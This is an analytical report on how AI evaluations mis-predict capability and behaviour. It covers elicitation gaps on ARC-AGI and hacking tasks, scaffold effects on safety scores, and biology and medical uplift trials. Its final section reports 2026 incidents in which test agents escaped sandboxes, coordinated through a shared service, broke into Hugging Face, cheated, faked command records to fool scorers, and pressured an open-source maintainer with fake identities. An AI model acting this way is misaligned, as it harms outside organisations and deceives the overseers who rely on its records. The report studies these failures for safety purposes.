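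The measured gap between a model's scores under two testing methods is a minimum, because someone may later find an even better method. The gap is evidence of a failed forecast only if the better method came after the test that informed the release. If both scores are from the same day, they show only how much the result depends on the method.

### The same models on ARC-AGI

The clearest examples come from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, publishes scores for new models. In ARC-AGI-2, a model gets a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, it plays unfamiliar games without instructions, and its score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people.

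| Model | Benchmark | Original score | Score with a better method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | 54% | 23 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% | 36 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% | 100% | 70 points |

The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With ARC Prize's standard software, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other software uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Both scores in the table are for maximum reasoning effort, but the best result with OpenAI's context management, 99.9%, came at a lower setting.

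ARC Prize published both results on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched Astra, so they do not show the model improving over time. The gap depends on the other settings. At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard software and 98.0% with OpenAI's context management, a gap of about 80 points.

People can easily mistake a better method for a better model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol used the standard software, with which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra's lead with the same software was still very large, but much smaller than in that comparison.

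OpenAI raised Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark after release by changing two settings. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that ARC Prize's software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead of cutting it, Sol scored about three times as high with a sixth of the output.

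OpenAI ran this comparison itself and had an interest in a higher score, although ARC Prize's results for Astra suggest that the effect is real. ChatGPT and Codex already used both settings, so the original test ran the model under worse conditions than ordinary users had. A test of hacking ability with the same fault could understate what customers were able to do with the model on the day of its release.

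The company Poetiq wrote software that repeatedly improves Gemini 3 Pro's answers. ARC Prize (2025) verified the result and reports that the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. Claude Opus 5's original score is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The 100% is NVIDIA's claim about its own agent system.

### What one researcher got from three released models

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that Land, an independent researcher, built from models that AI companies had already released. ARC Prize announced in February 2026 that the system had scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, then the highest verified score. Alone, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro, which appears to be the Gemini model he used, scored 31%.

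Land's system has three models make up to 29 attempts in total at each puzzle, by working from text or pictures or by writing code. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts and choose the two answers the benchmark allows. The system scores 20 points higher than any of its models alone, at about 20 times the cost per task. Because it combines several models, the gain isn't strictly an elicitation gap. But GPT-5.2 makes 21 of the 29 attempts and does all the judging, so much of the gain probably comes from using GPT-5.2 better.

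The system solved 128 of the 167 public puzzles, but made at least one correct attempt on 144. Most of the difference came from choosing the wrong answer. A hacker would often avoid this problem by running each exploit to see whether it works. Tests that accept only one or two answers may therefore understate how useful a model is for tasks where the user can check the result.

Land had developed his method on older models in autumn 2025. He assembled the final version with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 in December and submitted it on the 15th. Outsiders may therefore have better methods ready before a new model comes out, and a developer can't assume they will need months to find them.

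The advantage did not last. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 by itself. Land had expected newer models to narrow the gap. UK AISI suggests that elicitation experiments could help forecast what future models will do.

### Measurements on hacking tasks

ARC-AGI tests harmless puzzle-solving, so a gap on it is weak evidence of how far tests underestimate dangerous abilities. Davidson, Denain and colleagues had already raised the general problem in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). UK AISI says research has found gains from elicitation comparable to training with 5 to 20 times as much computing power.

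In *Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, UK AISI tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, mathematics and medicine. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do*, models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million. Models needed at least 30 million to complete one simulated attack that takes a human expert about 20 hours.

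When the researchers raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of task that the leading models could complete rose from about 2 hours of expert work to about 14. A small budget hides models' ability to do long tasks most of all, because the tokens needed rise steeply with length. A task that takes an expert a minute uses thousands of tokens, one that takes an hour uses millions, and one that takes a week uses billions.

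More computation does not always help. In the same study, models stopped improving on medical questions within the standard computing limit. UK AISI found the largest benefits where a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit on a test of defending against attacks raised its score by only 0.9 points, well within chance variation. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of complete hacking tasks, raising the time limit from 30 to 60 minutes helped substantially, but raising it from 60 to 90 helped less.

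The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also finds that performance levels off. It estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing needs about 25 times as much computing in use to perform as well. This limits what a poorly funded attacker can do with an older model, though a state might be able to afford the computing.

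METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, treats ability as a curve of score against spending, which is a better description than a single number. METR does not appear to have published a recent measurement of the elicitation gap on dangerous tasks. No developer seems to have retested a model's hacking ability long after release and publicly reported how much its original test had missed. UK AISI's results show that tests with small budgets understate ability, but not how far any particular release decision was wrong.

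### Safety scores also depend on the setup

Propensity tests have a similar problem. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and unnecessary refusals. Each model answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold, producing 60,112 scored answers.

Two of the scaffolds made little difference on average. One had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and the other used several agents. Each lowered the share of safe answers by about 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance for treating results as equivalent. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines their answers. It lowered the share by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer in every 14 questions.

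Much of that drop may come from how it was measured. Map-reduce often removed the multiple-choice options before the copies saw the question. In a separate experiment, changing the same questions from multiple choice to open answers moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the score changes do not show that the models had become more or less safe.

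The effects differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer therefore can't correct for a scaffold by adjusting every model's score by the same amount. Gringras recommends testing each configuration separately, which seems right, although a developer can't test every scaffold its customers will build.

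Gringras acknowledges as a weakness that he built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. The main result for map-reduce held when he left that model out, but nobody appears to have repeated the study independently.

### Leaving a safety margin

One remedy is to act before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous if it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and expects better methods to add up to 20 points after release. It should then require stronger safeguards from any model that scores 30% or more. (Anthropic also uses "safety margin" for the harmless requests that Fable 5 blocks, which is a separate idea.)

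*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a related approach for future models, in which developers look for precursor abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and stop when they find them. This works only if there is enough time and computing between the two for a test to detect the precursors first. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can predict how large this gap will be, or whether it will exist.

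The same objection applies to a margin for better elicitation, because choosing its size means forecasting how much better methods will raise scores. In the invented example, a model that scored 29% would pass. If better software added 23 points, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, the model would reach 52% and cross the danger threshold. A 40-point margin would stop this model from passing, but it would also require stronger safeguards for every model above 10%, including many that would never become dangerous.

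The data are a poor basis for choosing between a margin of 20 points and one of 40. The measured gaps range from almost nothing to 70 points, and researchers are probably more likely to publish a large gain than a failure to find one. UK AISI found that newer models benefit more from large budgets, so a margin based on older models may be too small.

This makes any precise margin doubtful, but it is a weak reason to have no margin, because a margin of zero assumes that nobody will improve on the testers' methods. The ARC-AGI results make that assumption hard to believe.

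Testers can reduce the need for a large margin by testing more thoroughly. UK AISI now tests models at several computing budgets to find the points at which more computing stops helping, which it calls "minimum informative budgets". Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators more access than the public has, including fine-tuning and a version of the model without safety training. If testers with this access can't get a model to do something dangerous, ordinary customers are less likely to manage it.

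Both approaches take time and money. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that thorough evaluations are becoming longer and more expensive, while faster releases leave less time for them. Extra effort also won't help much if a model deliberately performs below its ability or if the testers don't know the best method.

### When the weights are public

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A developer that keeps them private can strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model if someone discovers a dangerous method.

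Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable computers can copy the model, fine-tune it and remove its safety training. The developer can't recall those copies. Evaluators also lose the advantage over the public that Barnett and Thiergart want to give them, because the public has the same access and much more time. Thieves who stole private weights would be in the same position as the public.

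Outsiders train open models further to improve their performance. In 2025, ARC Prize gave its second-place paper award to a method that fine-tunes language models on records of their own attempts at puzzles. The method raised the scores of open-source systems on ARC-AGI-1, the original benchmark, to as much as 52%.

Developers who test a model before releasing its weights therefore have to estimate what people could do with it after further training, for as long as anyone uses it. They would learn very little about this from testing only the finished chatbot with its refusals intact. The safety margin should also be larger than for a private model, because the developer will not be able to correct a mistake.

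Public weights make it easier to study capabilities that earlier testing methods missed. Researchers can test the same model years later with new methods, whereas a company may change or retire a private model before anyone can repeat the original test.

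## Biology and medical tests compared with trials on people

Researchers can often get better results from a model than its first testers did, but ordinary people who ask it for help may get much worse ones. Models have scored well on expert questions in biology and medicine, but in randomised trials, people who used them did not clearly do better than people who didn't. Tests of a model alone may therefore overestimate how much it changes what people can do.

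### How biology tests work

AI developers worry that a chatbot could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. They can't let volunteers try to make one, so most of their tests measure what the model knows. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) includes some typical examples of these tests for ChatGPT agent, which was released in July 2025 and could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer.

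| Test | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Answer 350 questions about problems in laboratory experiments | Above the average human score of 40%, but no better than earlier models |
| Faulty procedures | Explain in its own words how to fix 108 laboratory procedures | OpenAI's best result so far, but below the 42% scored by the median scientist |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions on things people usually learn only by doing the work or knowing those who do | Above the 63% scored by a strong expert, but below the 80% that experts reached by consensus |

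Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity also spent three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could help people considerably, especially graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skills and judgment. The model made mistakes that could waste months of work, even for someone with some experience.

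### OpenAI's precautionary classification

OpenAI classifies a model as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but it applied the classification and the extra safeguards anyway. Its earlier models had come close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model past it. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent was the first OpenAI product with this classification. In August, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way.

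Evidence that novices usually fail would not make OpenAI's decision to add safeguards a mistake, because the company did not have to believe they would succeed. Too much caution would have denied some biologists useful answers, whereas missing a real danger could have killed many people. But the tests did not measure whether a novice can turn a model's answers into successful laboratory work, which is the step that matters most for the threshold.

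### Measuring uplift

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift, the improvement that a model brings to people's performance, as a ratio:

uplift ratio = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

If 10% of people complete a task using ordinary resources and 15% complete it when they also have a model, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. If nobody succeeds without the model but some people do with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model gives people a new ability.

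The ratio doesn't show how common success is. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% gives a ratio of 3, while a rise from 30% to 60% gives a ratio of 2. A study should report the success rates as well.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people without the model, people with it, and the model alone. Testing the model alone helps show whether people using it do better or worse than it does by itself. They also want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, such as a fivefold increase, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. Most existing studies are much too small for this.

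### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind that the researchers knew of, held in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading AI developers, helped fund the trial and advised on parts of the design, but had no authority over the design.

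Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet, including search engines, textbooks and videos, with language models blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

Participants had eight weeks to complete five tasks, with no instruction in how to do them:

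1. Measure small amounts of liquid accurately.
2. Grow human cells and keep them alive.
3. Assemble two pieces of DNA (molecular cloning).
4. Produce a harmless virus in human cells.
5. Measure the amount of RNA in a sample.

Together, the tasks modelled reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers chose in advance completing tasks 2 to 4 as the primary endpoint, or main outcome. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

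| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks 2 to 4 | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the primary endpoint, the uplift ratio was 0.79, so the group with models did slightly worse. But this result depends on only nine people, and if two more people with models had finished, that group would have been ahead. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

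The trial had too little statistical power because the work turned out to be much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The team combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a person with language models would be 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task as a person without them. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 85% probability that it is above 1. This is weak evidence of a benefit, since the interval includes both a moderate drop in success and a large increase, and the team had not planned the analysis in advance.

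The trial makes very large effects unlikely. A fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect, lies well outside both intervals. But both intervals include a doubling, so a policymaker who would worry about an increase of that size can't take much reassurance from the result.

The best evidence that models helped comes from the cell task, which people with models completed about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates is less certain. It was just short of statistical significance among all participants (p = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025), but leaving out the others can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. The team also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons.

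A larger share of people with models than without them also succeeded at 21 of the 22 individual steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people appear at every step and usually have to pass one to reach the next.

### What the forecasters got wrong

In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) had forecast that 27% of people with models and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks. Both forecasts were too high. Only 5.2% of people with models succeeded, which is far below 27% even allowing for chance.

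But the forecasts imply an uplift ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's confidence interval. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work was for novices, though the trial doesn't show whether they also overestimated how much the models would help.

The result also should not be applied to the models of 2026, because most participants' work relied on older models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks of the study and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, which could also involve specialised tools or expert elicitation of the sort that raises scores on other tests.

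### A medical trial that also tested the models alone

A chatbot can't do laboratory work by itself, so the biology trial had no model-only group. Comparing a model alone with people is easier for medical advice, because the model can read a description of symptoms and answer the same questions as a person. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in a trial with 1,298 UK adults, published in *Nature Medicine* as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

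Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache. Participants chose what they would do on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each group gave 600 answers.

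| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot did about as well at choosing the level of care as people with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The chatbots therefore seem to have made people worse at naming conditions.

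The medical trial shows over-prediction much more clearly than the biology trial. It was larger, success was common enough to measure, and the same models did far better alone than with users. Its main weakness is that the data are old, collected between August and October 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but don't know whether their users will do better.

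### Benchmarks and simulated patients

The researchers also tried two cheaper tests for predicting these failures, both added after they had registered the plan for the main trial. They first gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a medical benchmark, covering the conditions that appeared in the scenarios. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

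The researchers then replaced the human participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right level of care or all chose the wrong one. Their scores for naming conditions were unrelated to those of real people.

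OpenAI's deployment simulation partly avoids this problem by using real people's messages, but it wouldn't show whether they understood the advice.

These comparisons mostly show that tests without human participants could not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. The trial included only three models, so the comparisons provide little evidence on whether a model with a higher benchmark score helps its users more, which is what a developer choosing between two versions needs to know.

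Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, so that developers don't have to run a large trial for every new model. The medical results make this look difficult. Researchers would need trials of many models to fit such a formula, and would have to check its predictions on models they hadn't used to fit it.

### Where the models' knowledge got lost

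The medical conversations show fairly directly how a model can have the right answer and still fail to help. The figures below for the middle stage vary by model.

| Stage | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model receives the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model talks to a participant | 65.7–73.2% |
| Participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% |

Some of the loss came from incomplete questions. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out important information. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. A doctor would normally ask for the missing information, but a test that supplies every symptom doesn't measure whether a model will ask.

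People also had trouble using the answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were correct. The conditions people chose were only slightly more accurate than the models' full lists, so people were not very good at picking out the correct ones.

Some of the errors also came from the models. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

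Something similar probably happened in the laboratory. For the cloning task, the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet-only group, but were no quicker to request the right ones. An experienced biologist might have spotted the mistakes.

Lack of hands-on skill is a further obstacle, because written instructions can't easily show someone how to keep cells free of contamination. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. But this is only a partial explanation, because more than half of the internet-only group completed the cell task, which depends heavily on practical technique. The researchers had expected far fewer to complete it.

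Practice with the models might help. Participants who used them more did no better on the cell task, but this is weak evidence against practice because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

### Whether skilled people gain more

Trials on novices may understate how much a model can help experts. A trained biologist can ask a precise question, notice a bad answer and act on a good one. The seven experts who tested ChatGPT agent expected it to be more useful to experts than to novices, and the hackers who used Claude Code for espionage got a great deal of help from it even though it often made things up.

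In June 2026, Anthropic similarly warned that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. According to HLTH (2026), Anthropic cited concern about well-resourced attackers when it strengthened its biology safeguards. The public version of the model, Fable 5, passed many biology requests to the less capable Opus 4.8.

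Anthropic's tests have moved in the same direction. MCNAIR, which reviewed the company's risk assessment for Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It therefore concentrates on whether models can replace or speed up experts. But treating a model as dangerous is a precaution and doesn't show how much the model helps novices. Even for Mythos 5, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to make such weapons, according to the news article *Behold Mythos!*.

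Medical research gives some reason to doubt that expertise solves the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone. In another study, AI assistance did not make radiologists better at reading chest X-rays.

Experts also have less room to improve on tasks they can already do. If a biologist has an 80% chance of success without a model, a model that makes success certain gives an uplift ratio of only 1.25. The ratio can be large only for projects that experts usually fail at without a model, which is one reason to worry more about novel weapons than known ones.

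Anthropic's statement is its own judgment from pre-release tests, and it concerns a version of the model that the public can't use. The forecast is plausible but is not yet evidence that skilled attackers have gained anything. A trial that randomly gave the model to some trained biologists and not to others would test the claim more directly.

### From trial results to harm

Neither trial measured harm. In the laboratory trial, the researchers supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the tasks and had people complete them separately. A real attacker would have to obtain everything, combine the steps while working with a dangerous virus and avoid getting caught. But an attacker could also spend much longer than eight weeks and get help from other people.

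The participants in the medical trial were not ill, and they may have taken less care over an imaginary headache than over a real one. Success in either trial is a surrogate endpoint, a result that stands in for the outcome researchers care about. For example, someone with a real brain haemorrhage who follows advice to lie down in a dark room could die, or survive because a relative calls an ambulance.

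## AI agents that acted without authorisation in 2026

The volunteers in the laboratory and medical trials often failed to turn a model's knowledge into results, but an AI agent can act on its knowledge without relying on a person. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to do this, so the models' misbehaviour led directly to harm without any misuse by a person.

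### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to turn a particular software flaw into a working attack and prove it has succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of hidden data. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept it away from the internet and other agents.

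The agents got out through flaws in a service they shared for downloading software. They also used the service as a message board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. There appears to be no published estimate of what the break-in cost Hugging Face.

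Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model, also took part. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, puts Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%. That share depends partly on how many of the agents ran on each model, so it doesn't show that agents running on Sol were less likely to take part.

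### What drove the agents

Impossible tasks seem to have been a major cause. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

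OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work on a task. It had given some of them far more computing power than its customers can use.

The agents had little need to attack anyone. METR reports that they worked out within hours how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could have submitted correct answers. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, which OpenAI's version did not do. They went to Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the scorer.

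OpenAI says more simply that the agents were trying to find the solutions. METR's explanation is more specific and draws on the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators had so much text to read that they had to rely heavily on AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models they were investigating. The two accounts are compatible, since Greenblatt says that some agents were looking for answers to particular tasks.

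The agents' reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined because it might help the group. If a test had asked these models whether such an attack was allowed, they would probably have answered correctly, but their answers would have predicted their behaviour poorly.

### Why testing agents one at a time could miss this

METR looked at 533 agents that were already active on the message board, and more than 90% of them joined the attack soon after it began. Many propensity tests would miss this spread between agents because they run each agent separately and count how many misbehave.

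Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would set up a message board on its own, and that nearly every agent that finds the board would join in. A test of 1,000 isolated agents would have about a 90% chance of missing this behaviour. If the developer then ran 30,000 agents, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one would set up a board, and hundreds more might join it. These figures are invented, but OpenAI did launch tens of thousands of agents in the July tests.

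Some agents also tampered with the records of what they had done. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command. These were small trials, and the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. But testers often use records like these to count misbehaviour, so tampering on a larger scale could make a model look better behaved than it is.

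### What earlier tests had reported

There was no published forecast to check for the research model, because system cards accompany releases and OpenAI had no plans to release it. OpenAI does not appear to have published any result from before the break-in on how often the model exceeded its authorised scope. It says it created a test of how often models attack systems outside their task in ExploitGym only after the incident.

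Outsiders can't fill the gap now because OpenAI has restricted access to the model. METR could not run it, and the terms of METR's investigation excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

More was known about GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had correctly forecast that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions in employees' coding sessions more often than GPT-5.5. A reader could have concluded from this that Sol was more likely to overstep its instructions. But coding for OpenAI's staff is very different from attacking software with the classifiers off, and OpenAI had not forecast that hundreds of agents would cooperate.

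UK AISI's hacking tests were closer to the conditions of the break-in. The institute counted how often models cheated by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to complete the task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model tried to cheat in at least some runs. Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards. UK AISI published these results on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, which was too late for them to serve as a public warning.

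By late July, METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Someone who knew of these incidents could reasonably have forecast that agents would break rules during hacking tests, but would have found it much harder to forecast the victim, the scale or the date.

### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI's staff had better evidence than any system card, because similar behaviour had already appeared in training and testing.

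| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | No response described |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to agents taking ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Staff investigating an outage found that someone had taken administrator control of the shared service | Took the service offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |

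On 8 July, agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led it to respond earlier. It also says its incident response leaders did not understand the message board's significance at the time.

Outsiders cannot judge how strong a warning the June alert was at the time, because OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. The discovery on 5 July was a much clearer warning. By then OpenAI had evidence that agents in its tests would attack the systems around them and could succeed. It relied on the repaired isolation to hold when it restarted the tests, so its mistake was mostly that it misjudged how well its own security would work.

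OpenAI's later review of training records found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them during one of the training runs behind the research model, so OpenAI could also have measured this trend earlier. Training sometimes rewarded the probing. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer it was running on to change the time, and got a reward.

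OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system after seeing what the agents had done, so detecting this incident is weaker evidence that the system works than detecting a new one would be.

### UK AISI's runs on the live internet

UK AISI had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents attacked simulated networks. The agents had live internet access, and the developers' hacking classifiers were switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

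The report's figures allow a rough comparison of the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall rate of 8% depends heavily on which models UK AISI ran. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5 and its rate had stayed the same, about 26 would have included unsanctioned actions.

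In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence that any of the runs caused harm, although it says several came close.

The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This makes the true rates even less certain than the small numbers alone would.

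The test setup contributed too. Errors in some prompts made it seem impossible to finish the task without going beyond it, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI says the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several they were not, but did not specify how they could use the internet.

Unlike the Hugging Face case, this incident can be compared with an earlier test by the same institute on similar tasks, UK AISI's cheating test. That test correctly indicated that Sol would sometimes break the rules. Sol's cheating rate of 12.6% was about four times the 3% in the live runs, but the two figures measure different things, since an agent can cheat without touching a real organisation. Mythos Preview had cheated less often than Sol, but the later Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions much more often. A developer that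 used the older Claude model's results to predict the newer one's behaviour would probably have been too optimistic.

UK AISI did not expect behaviour this serious. It had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access, and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models became more capable.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day as UK AISI. The Decoder notes that Anthropic had also reported agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. UK AISI sees a common pattern in its own incident and those at the two companies. Harm can come from capable agents exceeding their authorised scope during internal research, as well as from people misusing public models.

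### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI said in the system card that it was better aligned than Sol and "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope". In its safety overview, OpenAI also said that Astra was significantly less likely to take actions such as making unauthorised transactions or getting around controls in realistic browsing and office tasks.

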